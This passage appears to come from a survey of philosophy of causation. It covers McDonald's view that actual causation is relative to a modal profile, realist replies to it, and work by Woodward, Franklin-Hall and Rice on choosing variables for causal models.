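McDonald argues that even judging a model's accuracy requires us to say which facts could have been different, because accuracy doesn't depend only on the situation and the model. McDonald calls a set of background possibilities a modal profile.

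Suppose two lamps share a switch. The first lamp is on when the switch is up, and the second when it is down. The switch moves a length of copper wire that can complete only one circuit at a time. If we hold the amount of wire fixed, the lamps cannot both be on, so exclusivity and distinctness require a single variable that represents which lamp is on. If we also consider possibilities with more wire, both lamps can be on, and the same rules require two variables.

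The railway switch raises the same question. Halpern and Hitchcock object to using separate variables for whether the train is on the left track and whether it is on the right, since it can't be on both. They prefer variables for whether each track is blocked. McDonald replies that there could have been a second train. The two variables are legitimate if we allow for that possibility, and flipping the switch then counts as a cause of the train's arrival. If we allow only one train, we need a single variable for which track it is on, and flipping the switch is not a cause.

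In the next example, whether a model's equation is accurate depends on what we hold fixed. Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet chip. Consider a model in which Alice pecks exactly when the chip is red. The model is accurate if we hold fixed what the factory makes, because any red chip in the yard is then scarlet. It is inaccurate if the chip could have been any color, because Alice would have ignored a crimson chip.

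In the accurate version, the chip's being red is a cause of the peck. On any account that requires only one apt model, being red is then simply a cause. McDonald thinks this verdict is at least highly misleading, because redness is too general and was correlated with pecking only because of what the factory happened to make.

An example adapted from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio yields a cause that seems irrelevant. The Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:15, and biscuits are available only then, in a tearoom at least twenty minutes away. If we hold these facts fixed, the Prince can't do both, so we can use one variable with the values "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant". Eating the biscuits then passes the but-for test as a cause of the wilting. If the biscuits also give him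 a stomachache, a similar model makes his failure to water the plant a cause of the stomachache.

The lock and the layout of the palace are not enough for the second verdict, since neither stops the Prince from staying in his room. We also have to hold fixed that he does one thing or the other. The first verdict still holds if we add a third value for doing neither, because the plant still thrives only if he waters it.

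### McDonald's relativism

McDonald concludes in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* (2022) that actual causation is itself relative to a modal profile. The chip's being red caused Alice to peck given what the factory makes, but not given that the chip could have been any color. Simply saying that redness was a cause seems wrong because it leaves out which colors were possible.

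On this view, people have practical reasons to prefer some backgrounds to others. A causal claim that holds in most ordinary circumstances is widely useful, but the claim that redness makes Alice peck is useful only to someone who keeps track of where the chips come from.

McDonald still counts as a realist, because once we choose a modal profile, what causes what is not up to us. But McDonald gives up objectivity, in the sense of there being a single correct causal structure. Halpern and Hitchcock locate the subjective element in the modeller's choice of variables, whereas McDonald holds that the choice of background possibilities helps determine which variables are permissible.

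The idea also applies to the bottle. Under the 2015 definition, Suzy's throw is a cause only if Billy's rock could have failed to hit. If we hold his perfect aim fixed, her throw is not a cause relative to that background. A relativist could accept this or say that holding Billy's aim fixed is not allowed.

The second answer seems better, but it requires a limit on what we may hold fixed. Every equation in a model describes a regularity. If we could hold every regularity fixed, no two connected variables would be independent, and we would have no interventions left to consider. The amount of wire may seem more natural to hold fixed than a child's aim, but we still need to explain why.

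### Replies from realists

One could object that the relativity results from using small models, and that a universal model representing all the ways things could have gone would be accurate without qualification. McDonald answers that no such model is possible, citing an argument by Hausman, Stern and Weinberger (2014). In some physical systems, changing the initial conditions changes the structure of the system, so one model cannot represent all the possibilities. For example, if X depends on Y under some conditions and Y depends on X under others, a model with one fixed order of variables cannot include both dependences.

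Another reply is that a model should represent only serious possibilities. A second train is not a serious possibility, so the flip is not a cause. The rule also helps with omissions. The Queen's plant would have survived if she had watered it herself, but we may not want to call her failure to water it a cause of its death. If her watering it was not a serious possibility, no apt model includes it. McDonald points out that a realist must then say what makes a possibility serious without appealing to human interests. If seriousness depends on our interests, then what caused what partly depends on them too.

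Halpern and Hitchcock keep such possibilities in the model and rank them by normality. In one of their examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him, though any of the others could have. A world in which the assigned doctor treats Billy is more normal than the actual world, while a world in which another doctor treats him is less normal. So only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause of Billy still being ill the next day.

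They acknowledge that a modeller could use the ranking to reject almost any causal claim, and they look to psychology and law for limits. If a seat belt breaks, a court can treat it as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but will blame the circumstances of the accident if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force. Such standards limit the modeller's choice, but the verdict still depends on people, because people wrote the standards.

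A realist might instead try to handle the pigeon case by requiring causes to be proportional to their effects, meaning sufficient for the effect and free of unnecessary detail. But which cause is proportional also depends on the background. If the chip could have been any color, the requirement favors scarlet over red, because red is not sufficient. In the factory yard, it favors red, which is sufficient there and less detailed than scarlet.

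McDonald also mentions two responses that do not require a new rule for models. A theory of events might independently specify how a particular event could have gone differently, which would fix the background. Or a realist could concede that actual causation depends partly on us while maintaining that the causal structure beneath it does not. Anyone who already accepts that the equations are objective loses little by choosing the second response. They can no longer hope that the world alone determines whether the flip caused the arrival, but they keep everything needed to predict what another setting of the switch would do.

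### Choosing variables for a purpose

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, notes that many methods of finding causes give different results depending on which variables are used. Woodward assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing them. These criteria belong to the interventionist approach, which links causes to what would happen if someone manipulated them. McDonald suggests that such criteria, treated as rules of thumb with exceptions, may be the most we can hope for.

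In 2008 Woodward stopped defining contributing causes relative to a set of variables, and his new definition resembles the view that one apt model is enough for a causal claim to be true. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the older definition, arguing that causal concepts should help people reason about how to manipulate things, and that what people can manipulate depends on which variables they consider.

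One criterion is that an intervention on a variable should have a clear meaning. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses the example of total cholesterol. A treatment could raise the total by raising LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, or by raising HDL cholesterol, which does not. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on the heart.

The criterion also counts against one reading of Hall's substitution. Suppose X stands directly for whether A and D agree, rather than for what the context would have made them do. A and D are both actually 1. We can make them disagree by changing A, which makes B 0, or by changing D, which leaves B at 1. An intervention on X is then as ambiguous as one on total cholesterol. The naive model of the bottle meets the criterion, however, because it is clear what it means to stop Billy from throwing.

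Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, doubts that Woodward's earlier theory puts enough constraints on the choice of variables. Supporters had used the theory to explain why the abstract explanations of biology, psychology and economics are sometimes the best ones. Franklin-Hall argues that, without effective constraints, the theory either gives no reason to prefer them to more detailed explanations or implies that we should prefer explanations that are too abstract.

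Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, looks to scientific practice for constraints on variable choice. Scientists can use only the measurements, data and modelling techniques they have, a limitation that Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". Rice argues that they should justify their choice of variables by appealing to such limits, and derives criteria that apply to most kinds of scientific modelling.

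This is a good reason to excuse a modeller for leaving something out, but it doesn't show whether the omission affects the verdict. Two investigators of the same plane crash might use different variables because they have different instruments, and each could be justified in using the model that their data support. But if only one model includes a valve that failed, the other investigator's lack of a sensor is not evidence that the valve played no part in the crash.
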